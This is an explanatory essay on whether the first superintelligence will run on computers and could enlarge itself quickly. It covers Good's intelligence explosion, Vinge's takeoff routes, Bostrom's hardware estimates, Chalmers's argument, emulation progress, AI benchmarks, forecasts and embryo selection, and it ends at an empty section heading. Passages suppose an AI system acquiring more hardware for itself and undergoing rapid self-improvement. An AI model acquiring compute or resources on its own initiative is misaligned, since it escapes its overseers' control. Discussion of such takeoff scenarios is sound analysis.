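# Will superintelligence run on computers, and could it then enlarge itself quickly?

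## The argument and where it comes from

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, whatever it is made of. Writers have argued since the 1960s about how fast such a system could grow. One argument starts from the fact that people can add processors to a computer but can't add neurons to a brain on demand. A program that runs on a thousand processors can often run on two thousand. So if the first superintelligence does much of its thinking on computers, its operators can enlarge it by buying more machines, and at some point it may start buying them itself.

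Laid out in steps, the argument has four premises:

1. The first superintelligence will have a large computing component: digital hardware, rather than human brains or other living tissue, will do much of its thinking.
2. More hardware makes such a system more able.
3. The system, or the people who run it, can get more hardware quickly.
4. Gains in ability help to produce further gains.

The conclusion is that rapid self-augmentation is plausible. Self-augmentation means that a system raises its own ability by adding hardware or improving its software.

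"Plausible" is a good deal weaker than "likely". Suppose someone gives each premise an 80 per cent chance and treats the four as independent. They then all hold with a probability of 0.8⁴, about 41 per cent, which is less than even and still far too much to ignore. (They are probably not independent. A system that is good at research may also be good at earning the money for chips.)

Each premise could also be false even if the others are true. Geneticists might produce the first superhuman mind in living tissue rather than on a computer. A program might gain almost nothing from twice as many chips. Chip makers might have sold their output years ahead. Or each improvement might be harder to find than the last, as the economist Robin Hanson has long argued. Even then, the conclusion could still be true, since a system that cannot get more hardware might still rewrite its own software.

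### More hardware or better software

Compute is the amount of calculation that a system has available or uses. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. They measure hardware speed in operations per second (FLOP/s). A machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a million seconds, about eleven and a half days, performs 10²¹ FLOP.

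AI developers use compute in three ways. Training compute produces a model by adjusting a program's internal numbers until it performs well. Inference compute runs the finished model. Experimental compute tests research ideas before a final training run. A new chip can serve any of these purposes, but how soon it helps varies a lot. Extra inference compute lets a finished model work longer on a problem, or run in more copies, the same day. Extra training compute yields nothing until the training run ends, which can take months. Extra experimental compute yields only the ideas that someone finds with it.

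The standard measure of software improvement, as distinct from added hardware, is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a given ability can be reached with half the training compute. Researchers call algorithmic efficiency (A) multiplied by physical compute (C) "effective compute", so doubling either A or C doubles effective compute.

The two doublings come about differently, though. Someone has to think of a better algorithm, but every machine in the building can then use it at almost no further expense. More hardware can be built without a new idea, but it takes a factory, electricity, money and time. Premise 3 is about hardware alone. Premise 4 covers both, so a system could satisfy it by finding better algorithms without acquiring any new chips.

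### Good's machine and Vinge's four routes

Premise 4 is the oldest part of the argument. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but no one did.

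Good's reasoning is entirely about machines designing better machines. In that passage he did not discuss what the machine runs on or where its successors' parts come from. He also gave no rate, so a machine that took fifty years to produce each successor would still fit his definition.

Hardware became prominent in the argument with Vinge (1993), *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, named four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might reach it by themselves. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as one superhuman entity. The interface between a person and a computer might become so close that the user counts as superhuman. Finally, biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge based his timing mainly on the steady progress of computer hardware and said he would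 be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Versions of the essay differ slightly on how much the four routes depend on computers. In the original, Vinge held that AI, networks and interfaces "depend in large part on improvements in computer hardware". A lightly reworded text with the same copyright year, Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, omits "in large part". Neither text connects biology with hardware. Vinge (2013), in *Technological Singularity*, a reprint that includes comments from 2003, adds that the biological route also depends on hardware, "although in an indirect way". Vinge did not explain the remark, but presumably meant that biologists need computers for their research.

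This is the best early support for premise 1, because it does not require pure AI to come first. In both a network with its users and a person with a very close computer interface, computers would do part of the thinking, and their owners could extend that part. The computing component would be missing only if biology alone produced superintelligence first. Vinge's point that the biological route would depend indirectly on computers does not support the premise, because a brain improved with the aid of computers is still a brain, and more processors would not enlarge it.

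Three of the four routes depend on better hardware, but this doesn't show how likely any of them is. A route can also depend on better hardware even if most of the thinking happens outside the computer. For example, a person with an excellent link to a modest computer might be superintelligent only because of the link and still do nearly all the thinking in their own brain.

Vinge's reason for expecting speed also concerned hardware. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, because each variation has to be tried in the real world. Humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought computers that ran the same trials faster still would open a gap of similar size. In the later version, Vinge distinguished a "hard takeoff", a transition to superhuman control within a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", which lasts decades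 or more than a century. "Rapid" in the argument's conclusion can mean anything between these, and a takeoff lasting a decade needs far less evidence to be plausible than one lasting a week.

He expected the software to arrive late, after many false starts, when hardware was already much more powerful than the brain. If so, the world would have more computing hardware than the first successful program needed, and the program could spread into the surplus. Later writers called this situation a hardware overhang.

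Vinge also raised an objection to premise 2. In the reprint, he said the strongest argument against the whole idea was that people may build the hardware but never learn to organise it. He half-jokingly stated this as "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", by which the maximum possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Each doubling of hardware would then add the same amount. A thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, would add ten equal steps, each requiring twice as much additional hardware as the one before. In a later talk, Vinge (2005) repeated the law and called the singularity "not at all a sure thing", though he still thought it the most likely future short of catastrophe.

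### Bostrom's estimate

The philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to put numbers on the hardware. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and he left the material open: a digital computer, a set of networked computers or cultured brain tissue would all count. Companies and the scientific community would not, because they are not intellects. (One cannot, he noted, hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.)

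Bostrom estimated the brain's processing power from the signals its neurons send. About 10¹¹ neurons, with 5 × 10³ synapses each, pass signals at an average of 10² per second, and each signal carries perhaps 5 bits. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷ operations per second and treated as close to an upper bound. He took a lower figure, 10¹⁴, from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had compared the human retina with computer programs that detect edges in images and scaled the result up to the whole brain. Bostrom then used Moore's law to assume that processor speed doubles every twelve to eighteen months. At that rate, the fastest supercomputers would reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

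The lower forecast came true on time. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, but he saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. This shows that matching one estimate of the brain's raw computing power was not enough to produce such a breakthrough. It does not quite refute Bostrom, because he had allowed up to another decade before AI researchers could use machines of that size.

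Bostrom gave several reasons to expect human-level AI to lead to superhuman AI. AIs would help to build better AIs, as Good had argued. Investors would put in more money once the machines reached human level. One AI could acquire another's skills by copying its program or its learned connections, without repeating the training. Even if nobody improved the software, faster processors would make the same mind think faster. After a few doublings of speed, it would be a "weak superintelligence", with about the same abilities as a human brain but much faster.

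Vinge had used "weak superhumanity" for the same thing. He doubted that speed alone would achieve much, since a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years would probably still reach no human insight. The potential speed is large, though. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, says the components of a digital mind could be ten million times faster than biological ones.

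However, the speed argument of 1998 supports a slower process than it seems to. If speed doubled every eighteen months, an AI would think eight times as fast after four and a half years, and the chip industry, not the AI, would set that pace. Bostrom concluded that even massive extra funding for more chips would buy only a very modest increase in computing power in the short term. The fastest computer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, and the US government had ordered one twice as fast for $94 million.

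In a postscript of August 2000, Bostrom described IBM's plan to exceed 10¹⁵ operations per second through massive parallelism rather than dramatically faster processors. He also proposed measuring progress by the computing power that a fixed sum of money can buy. Parallelism matters for premise 3 because a larger budget can buy more processors, and so a larger machine, without waiting for the next generation of chips.

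Bostrom never claimed that superintelligence was likely to arrive soon. In 2008 he explained that he had meant to outline a case for it, and that, all things considered, he thought it less than 50% likely by 2033.

### The exchange of 1998

In the same year, Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson 1998). Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open debate followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. Bostrom pointed out that people used "singularity" for three distinct claims: that technological change becomes extremely fast, that somebody creates superintelligence, and that nobody can predict the world beyond that point. He doubted the third claim even if the other two were true. The hardware argument concerns only the step from superintelligence to very fast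 change, so it does not depend on the claim about prediction.

Muehlhauser (2012) later divided the argument differently, into how likely human-level AI is before 2100, how likely vastly superhuman AI is to follow, and whether the result would be good. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* splits the second question into how far AI can surpass humans and how much time and how many resources that would take. Similarly, one of premises 2 and 3 could be true without the other, since hardware might add a great deal of ability but take twenty years to build.

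Vinge's own bets reached the list through Hanson. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, a message that Hanson forwarded at his request, began by reducing his position to two points: superhuman intelligence looked achievable if technical progress continued, and progress after it would be harder to understand than progress before. The fuller text, which is among the posts selected in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), has a ranking that he made on 15 September and called "really foolish". From most to least probable, it runs:

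1. a very hard takeoff from "fine-grained distribution", that is, from great numbers of small networked computing devices;
2. no singularity, because people never learn to manage complex software;
3. intelligence amplification, meaning humans whose abilities computers extend, tied with "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's idea of a global superorganism, which Vinge later listed under the internet itself coming to life.

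The list does not name a stand-alone AI, and it ranks failure above amplification, but every success on it involves a great deal of computing. In the same message, Vinge remarked that advances in biotechnology might be only indirectly connected with Moore's law, a point he later added to the essay.

The posts also contain the most explicit early attempt to run Good's loop through hardware. Hanson quoted it from an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. Suppose that computers as capable as human engineers take two years to double the speed of computers. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes them two years of their own time but one year on the calendar. The one after that takes six months, and so on:

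2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

On paper, the series reaches infinite speed after four years. Hanson objected that the doubling time of hardware had not shortened in proportion to the number of people working on it. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the series to illustrate positive feedback and that it was not a plausible scenario, because nothing justified continuing the doublings forever or assuming that AIs had exactly human abilities. The series also omits the time needed to make the chips, counting only the engineers' thinking time.

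Yudkowsky (2007) later described the feedback without a fixed doubling time. In the strong form of the claim, each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Progress would then move to the timescale of transistors rather than neurons until it reached physical limits. If each improvement instead triggers an average of k others, with k less than one, the total gain is 1/(1 − k) times the original, which is double for k = 0.5 and ten times for k = 0.9. A system could therefore enlarge itself considerably and quickly without an explosion in Good's sense.

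## Whether a computer can be superintelligent, and how near present systems are

Premise 1 assumes that a computer can be superintelligent. People often confuse whether this is possible with whether the methods AI companies use now will achieve it soon. An answer to either question tells us little about the other. For example, heavier-than-air flight was physically possible in 1500, but nobody was close to achieving it.

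### The case that it is possible

The philosopher David Chalmers laid out the case as a chain of premises, so that a critic can see exactly what to deny. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels. "AI" is an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. On this scale, the superintelligence of premise 1 would lie somewhere between AI+ and AI++. The argument then has three steps:

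1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the claims about timing are modest. Each step also holds only "absent defeaters". Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a decision to ban the research would count, so a successful ban would not refute his argument.

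He offers two arguments for the first step. In the emulation argument, he claims that the brain is a machine, a complex system of parts that obey laws. He also claims that people will eventually be able to emulate it by copying its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce its behavior. Something that behaves like a human brain counts as AI, so he concludes that there will be AI.

Most of the dispute is about whether people will be able to copy a brain. Chalmers relies partly on the claim that a computer can simulate physical processes to any precision, down to the smallest scale, and some critics deny this. But an emulation probably doesn't need nearly that much precision. Brains keep working through fevers and small injuries, and they constantly replace their molecules, so most of the microscopic detail can't matter much to what a person says or does.

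The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster.

This argument is weaker than the first. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years and a whole planet, and it may have had extraordinary luck. We can't rule that out from the fact that intelligence evolved here, because only an intelligent species could ask the question, however unlikely its evolution was. Chalmers concedes that luck or an unrepeatable history could block the argument, and he claims only that it makes a prima facie case.

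The second step depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't extendible either, because making a faithful copy more faithful does not make it more intelligent than the original brain. Machine learning is extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Even if the first human-level AI were an emulated brain, Chalmers expects it would help people find an extendible method, for instance because emulated researchers could run on faster hardware.

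Someone who rejects the second step has to hold either that no system can be much more intelligent than a person, or that people can't build one that is. Both are possible, but it would be quite a coincidence if the limit fell exactly at the human brain, which has to fit through the birth canal and runs on about 20 watts.

The third step, Good's loop, depends on a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers describes how the thesis could fail. A 10 per cent gain in intelligence might lead to a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Compounded forever, those gains come to about 21 per cent. Premise 1 could still be true if the thesis fails, because human researchers could go on improving an extendible method themselves.

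### Non-computable thought, understanding and bodies

The physicist Roger Penrose, like the philosopher J. R. Lucas before him, argued from Gödel's theorem that human thought is not computation. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Penrose argued that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, and that the mathematician's mind therefore can't be running that system or any like it. He attributed the difference to quantum processes in the brain that no algorithm can reproduce.

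The usual reply is that the mathematician can see that the statement is true only by knowing that the system is consistent, and nobody knows this about the rules of their own thinking. Chalmers also replies that even if Penrose is right about the brain, nothing in the three steps requires AI to be a computer. If the brain uses special quantum processes, engineers could build a device that uses them too.

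This reply preserves Chalmers's conclusion but doesn't support premise 1, because such a device would not be digital hardware. Its owners might not be able to enlarge it by adding processors. So if Penrose were right about the brain, the hardware argument could fail even though superintelligence was possible. But it would fail only if non-computable thinking were also necessary for superhuman work. In some fields it clearly isn't, since chess programs beat every grandmaster by computation alone.

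The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that human skill does not consist in following explicit rules. Chalmers answers that skill may still be mechanical, for example if it comes from a network of simple units whose connections change with experience. Today's language models are networks of roughly this kind and run on ordinary digital chips, so Dreyfus's objection does not refute premise 1.

John Searle objected that a computer wouldn't understand anything. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person follows the rules for matching symbols and passes out answers that a native speaker would accept. The person understands none of it, and Searle argued that the same is true of a computer because it also only follows rules for symbols.

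Searle's story assumes from the start that the answers are as good as a native speaker's, so it places no limit on how a machine could behave. If a machine's chip designs were better than any engineer's, the chips would work whether or not the machine understood the designs, and its owners could use the chips to enlarge it. Chalmers rejects Searle's conclusion but sets the dispute aside by measuring intelligence entirely by what a system does, and the same measure can be used in the hardware argument.

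A further objection is that intelligence needs a body. Some hold a mild form of this view, that a mind has to learn by acting in a world and seeing what happens. Engineers can meet this requirement by connecting the program to a robot or a simulated body, and processors would still do the thinking. Others hold a strong form, that thinking takes place in the brain, body and surroundings together, so a brain alone, or a copy of one, would lack part of the process. This would make emulation harder, since the copy might need hormones and senses as well as neurons. But language models have learned to do a lot of intellectual work mostly from text, without a body, which is hard to reconcile with the strong form. The objection is more convincing for physical work, such as surgery or plumbing, where a system may also have to wait for real events before it can learn from them.

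Chalmers thinks the most important remaining objection is that something non-physical influences the brain and that no machine can copy it. He sees little evidence for this but does not consider the matter settled.

### What "more intelligent" could mean

Chalmers's levels depend on being able to compare the intelligence of a person, a mouse and a machine. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, tries to say what such a comparison would measure. He first separates intelligence from speed. If a simulated world and everyone in it run twice as fast, the inhabitants notice nothing and become no cleverer. If only one thinker speeds up, it has more time to think between events, and its decisions should improve. Even then, there may be a limit to how much anyone can do with a given amount of information.

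His own definition is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In the formal version, which he developed with Shane Legg, the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V is the total reward that the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Simple environments count for more, since one whose shortest program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. The score lies between zero and one. A theoretical agent called AIXI achieves the highest possible score, but no computer can run it because it requires calculations that no program can complete.

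If intelligence has a maximum, an unlimited explosion looks impossible. Hutter uses games to show how much such a limit matters. In noughts and crosses, perfect play is easy to learn, and no superintelligence could improve on it. Perfect play also exists in chess, but finding it by searching every line to the end is far beyond any existing computer, so players can keep improving for a very long time without reaching it.

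Whether intelligence appears to explode also depends on the scale used to measure it. If three programs have scores (I) of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, they are approaching a maximum of 1. Measured by 1/(1 − I), the same programs score 10, 100 and 1,000, which looks like an explosion. Hutter thinks the original scale is more sensible in the chess example, but "twice as intelligent" has no meaning without a chosen scale.

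Nobody knows where humans fall on Hutter's scale of intelligence. He doubts they are near the top but says he can't rule it out. His best evidence that greater intelligence is possible is an informal argument that humans are more intelligent than dogs, not just faster, and that there is no good reason to think the series stops with humans.

Chalmers shows that his argument does not need a single measure of intelligence. A better programmer, for example, may be able to build a system that programs better still. If some ability that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, rises along with programming ability, then both can increase rapidly, whether or not "intelligence" names any one thing. The hardware argument does not need a single measure either, because one can compare a machine with the best humans task by task.

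### How far brain emulation has come

The emulation argument does not establish when emulating a brain will be possible, and progress so far suggests that it is a long way off. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulating a brain from emulating it. A simulation matches the brain's outputs, while an emulation does so by reproducing the internal processes that cause them. The report's example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it will probably invent one. An emulation would either recall the real memory or report that there was none.

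To emulate a brain, researchers need a map of its wiring (a connectome), recordings of its activity and a computer model that fits both. The largest connectome by number of neurons is that of a male fruit fly, published in September 2026 in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues). It covers the brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, according to *A connectomics milestone* by Januszewski and Jain (2026), two of the Google researchers involved. Software did much of the tracing, but the reconstruction still took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an announcement by MRC LMB, a Cambridge laboratory that took part.

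A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron and its connections has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The real figure would probably be higher, because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a young fish. The largest piece of human brain mapped in this detail was about a cubic millimetre, and people had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

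Recordings of neural activity are also incomplete. By the time of the same report, the best recordings that told individual cells apart covered about 80 per cent of an animal's neurons at once. They were made in zebrafish larvae, and the method was too slow to catch every signal.

Simulations, by contrast, have already reached the size of a human brain. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 86 billion simple model neurons with 100 trillion synapses on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They derived the wiring statistically from brain scans and drew the strengths of the synapses at random, so the simulation isn't a copy of anyone's brain. They also left out learning, because biologists don't know enough about how synapses change to model it across a whole brain.

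The program saves memory partly by regenerating its synapses from a stored seed whenever a neuron fires, which works because they are random and never change. Nobody could do this with a real person's synapses, because their particular pattern is a large part of what an emulation has to preserve. The work does show that existing machines can handle the number of neurons. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, from November 2025, describes a smaller but more detailed model, a mouse cortex of almost ten million neurons in which the computer also tracks the flow of ions and the voltage along each cell's branches.

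The fruit fly is the largest animal for which researchers have both a complete wiring map and a simulation based on it. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes an influential 2024 model by Philip Shiu and colleagues, which gave every neuron the same properties and set the strength of each connection from the number of synapses. Though crude, the model predicted neural responses involved in feeding and grooming. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that a company, Eon Systems, says it has connected such a model to a virtual body. When the article appeared, Eon had not released the part that joined the fly's brain to the body. It planned to emulate a mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, within two years.

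After the release of the male fly's connectome, people posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find, and most did not run a full loop from sensing to movement. The fly that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had been trained so heavily on one track that it couldn't play others, and it made little use of what it saw. He also points out that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength, their delay or the electrical properties of the cells.

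A Stanford plan to build a digital twin of the human brain doesn't change this picture much yet. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported in November that scientists intend to collect the data over five years and that questions remain about whether the project is feasible or useful.

Emulation therefore looks unlikely to produce the first superintelligence soon. If it did, premise 1 would still be true. An emulated brain is computer-based, since it runs entirely on digital hardware, and its owners could add processors to run it faster or run more copies.

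### What present systems can do

In 2010, Chalmers thought the main obstacle to AI was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Machine learning has since produced systems that do much of what he had in mind, and several organisations measure how fast these systems are improving.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch AI put the rise since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, and an earlier Epoch page gave about 15. So progress has not slowed in that period. But no ECI score is defined as "human" or "superintelligent", so the index can't be used to work out how many points remain before superintelligence.

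Humans can solve all of ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive puzzles in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory of the game. The lower score is the fair one for comparing models, because the standard harness is the same for every company's model, but the higher score may be a better guide to what the whole system can do. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was human-level general AI.

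METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time that a skilled human needs for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours soon afterwards. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A model that completes almost all of them could have a true horizon of 20 hours or 200.

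Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimate in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, a horizon of 16 hours would grow to a working month, about 167 hours, in a little over a year. Nobody can check whether this is happening until someone builds a set of longer tasks. Even a confirmed horizon of a month would not amount to superintelligence, since the system would fail half the time at tasks a skilled person can do.

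Benchmarks also favour problems with answers that a computer can check. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried something closer to real research by giving AI agents the questions behind two papers that had not yet been published. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and both models are older than Astra, but the experiment suggests that the agents were weaker in research judgement than in programming. A system would need that judgement to far exceed the best scientists.

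The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks the shortfall is more fundamental. In September 2026, the French magazine Alliancy reported his view that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that a system trained mainly to predict text will not learn how the physical world works or how to plan in it. The ARC-AGI-3 results count somewhat against this view, since the puzzles require a player to discover how an unfamiliar environment works, although their small grids of coloured squares are much simpler than the physical world. LeCun wants to replace language models with other programs that learn, which would also run on computers. If he is right, superintelligence may come later, but premise 1 is no less likely to be true.

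### When forecasters expect it

Published forecasts differ by decades, partly because the forecasters are predicting different things.

The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, surveyed a panel of experts in April and May. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming it does arrive by then, the experts' median date was 2050, while superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, gave 2047. Because the 2050 date depends on that assumption, the experts' answers imply, very roughly, a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 per cent). The institute has said that recent benchmark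 results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The dates on Metaculus, a website where members of the public make forecasts, were much earlier in July 2026. The date for "weakly general AI" was August 2028. That question requires a single system to pass a conversation test and a few exams and to learn an old video game, which is far less than the institute's definition requires. The date for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. That question includes a harder conversation test and also requires the system to assemble a physical model car from its instructions.

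The AI Futures Project, which includes Kokotajlo and Lifland, expects much earlier dates than the institute's experts. In its best-known work, the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), AI overtakes the best humans at every cognitive task around the end of 2027. This is one possible course of events rather than a median forecast, but it concerns superintelligence itself, whereas the other forecasts concern less capable systems. A system can outperform nine out of ten professionals in every office job and still fall well short of the best humans, so anyone using those dates has to add the time from AGI to superintelligence. *AI 2027* allows months for this step, while Chalmers allowed decades for a comparable one.

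I. J. Good's forecast was too early, while models have quickly passed tests that were meant to stay difficult for longer. Both are reasons to be cautious about all of these dates and to accept a wide range. It is a serious possibility that superintelligence will arrive within a few years, and also that it will not arrive before 2050.

### How premise 1 could be false

Superintelligence may not arrive by any route within a period that anyone can plan for, in which case the hardware argument would have nothing to apply to. Present methods could stall before they achieve research judgement, with nothing ready to replace them. A war or an enforced ban could also delay superintelligence that long. None of this would show that a computer can't be superintelligent.

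The other way is that a superintelligence arrives but is not computer-based. It might be an artificial device that exploits the kind of physics Penrose had in mind, but nobody has shown that the brain uses such physics. A genetically improved brain is a more realistic candidate. The chance of this depends partly on how slowly AI develops, because a child with an improved brain would still take about twenty years to grow up. If computers reach superintelligence in the 2030s, biologists will have almost no time to get there first, but if computers take until the end of the century, several generations of such children could have grown up.

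## Biological, implanted and collective routes compared

Even several generations of genetically improved children would threaten premise 1 only if each generation were much more able than the last. The other rivals to a computer-based superintelligence are brain implants, living neurons grown for computing, and large organisations. To come first, a rival has to gain a lot of ability from each round of improvement and finish each round quickly. The hardware argument applies to a rival only if the improved mind can then enlarge itself.

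### Choosing among embryos

In embryo selection, a couple uses in vitro fertilisation (IVF) to create several embryos. A laboratory reads the DNA of a few cells from each, and the clinic implants the embryo with the best prediction.

The prediction is a polygenic score. Researchers compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results and estimate how strongly each of many common variants is associated with higher intelligence. To score an embryo, a program counts the embryo's copies of each variant, multiplies each count by the variant's estimated effect, and adds up the results. Lin and Plomin (2025), in *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’*, combined a score based on intelligence tests with one based on years of schooling. The combined score accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability among unrelated young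 British adults.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, made the best-known estimates of what selection could achieve. They put the gain at about 4 IQ points for the best of 2 embryos and about 24 for the best of 1,000. (IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.) These figures assume a much better score than anyone has. The simulation in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an essay on the statistics of the method, amounts to this formula:

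gain = 15 × √(R²/2) × e(n)

R² is the share of IQ variation that the score explains through the child's own genes. The formula halves it because siblings differ genetically about half as much as the population does. The last term, e(n), is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two draws and 3.24 for a thousand. Shulman and Bostrom's figures correspond to an R² of 50 per cent. The essay gives a ceiling of 14 per cent, from a large study of siblings, and 4.9 per cent for a score published in 2022. The formula then gives these gains in IQ points:

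| Embryos to choose from | R² = 50% | R² = 14% | R² = 4.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 12.9 | 7.6 |

Having 500 times as many embryos multiplies the gain by less than six.

The sibling figures are so low because a polygenic score partly predicts things that siblings share. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* explains that a score can pick up a person's ancestry, or the genes of the parents and so the home they provide. These help to distinguish strangers but not embryos of the same couple. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on the technology of 2016 and 2017, used data on unrelated people and gave an upper limit of 9 points for the best of ten embryos, which the sibling data reduce to 6.

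The laboratory's own study, *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), simulated embryos from real genomes and found an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points, assuming five embryos per couple. This is close to the formula's 2.7. Individual results vary widely. In large families with grown children, the child with the best height score was the tallest only about a quarter of the time, and height scores are more accurate than IQ scores.

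Five embryos is typical for an IVF cycle, but Exame's *QI antes do nascimento?* (2026), a Brazilian magazine article that draws on The Economist, reports that many couples get only two or three viable ones. Some of those fail to implant or end in miscarriage, so the child often comes from the second or third choice. When *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* allowed for such losses in two groups of real patients, the expected gain fell to between 0.4 and 0.7 points.

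American companies sell the service anyway. Stein (2026) describes one in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* that screens embryos for height, longevity and IQ as well as disease. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM, 2025) concluded that clinics should not yet offer polygenic screening even for disease, and its ethics committee opposes using it to select non-medical traits. Porneso (2026) says in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that the companies' promises have divided scientists.

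A child born from a selected embryo needs about twenty years to grow up and start work, and cannot add neurons afterwards, so further improvement can come only through that person's children. If parents in every generation chose the best of ten embryos and the gain stayed at 3.6 points, four generations would add about 14 points in a century. That could matter a great deal to a society, but it would not produce a superintelligence. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years.

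### Iterated selection and germline editing

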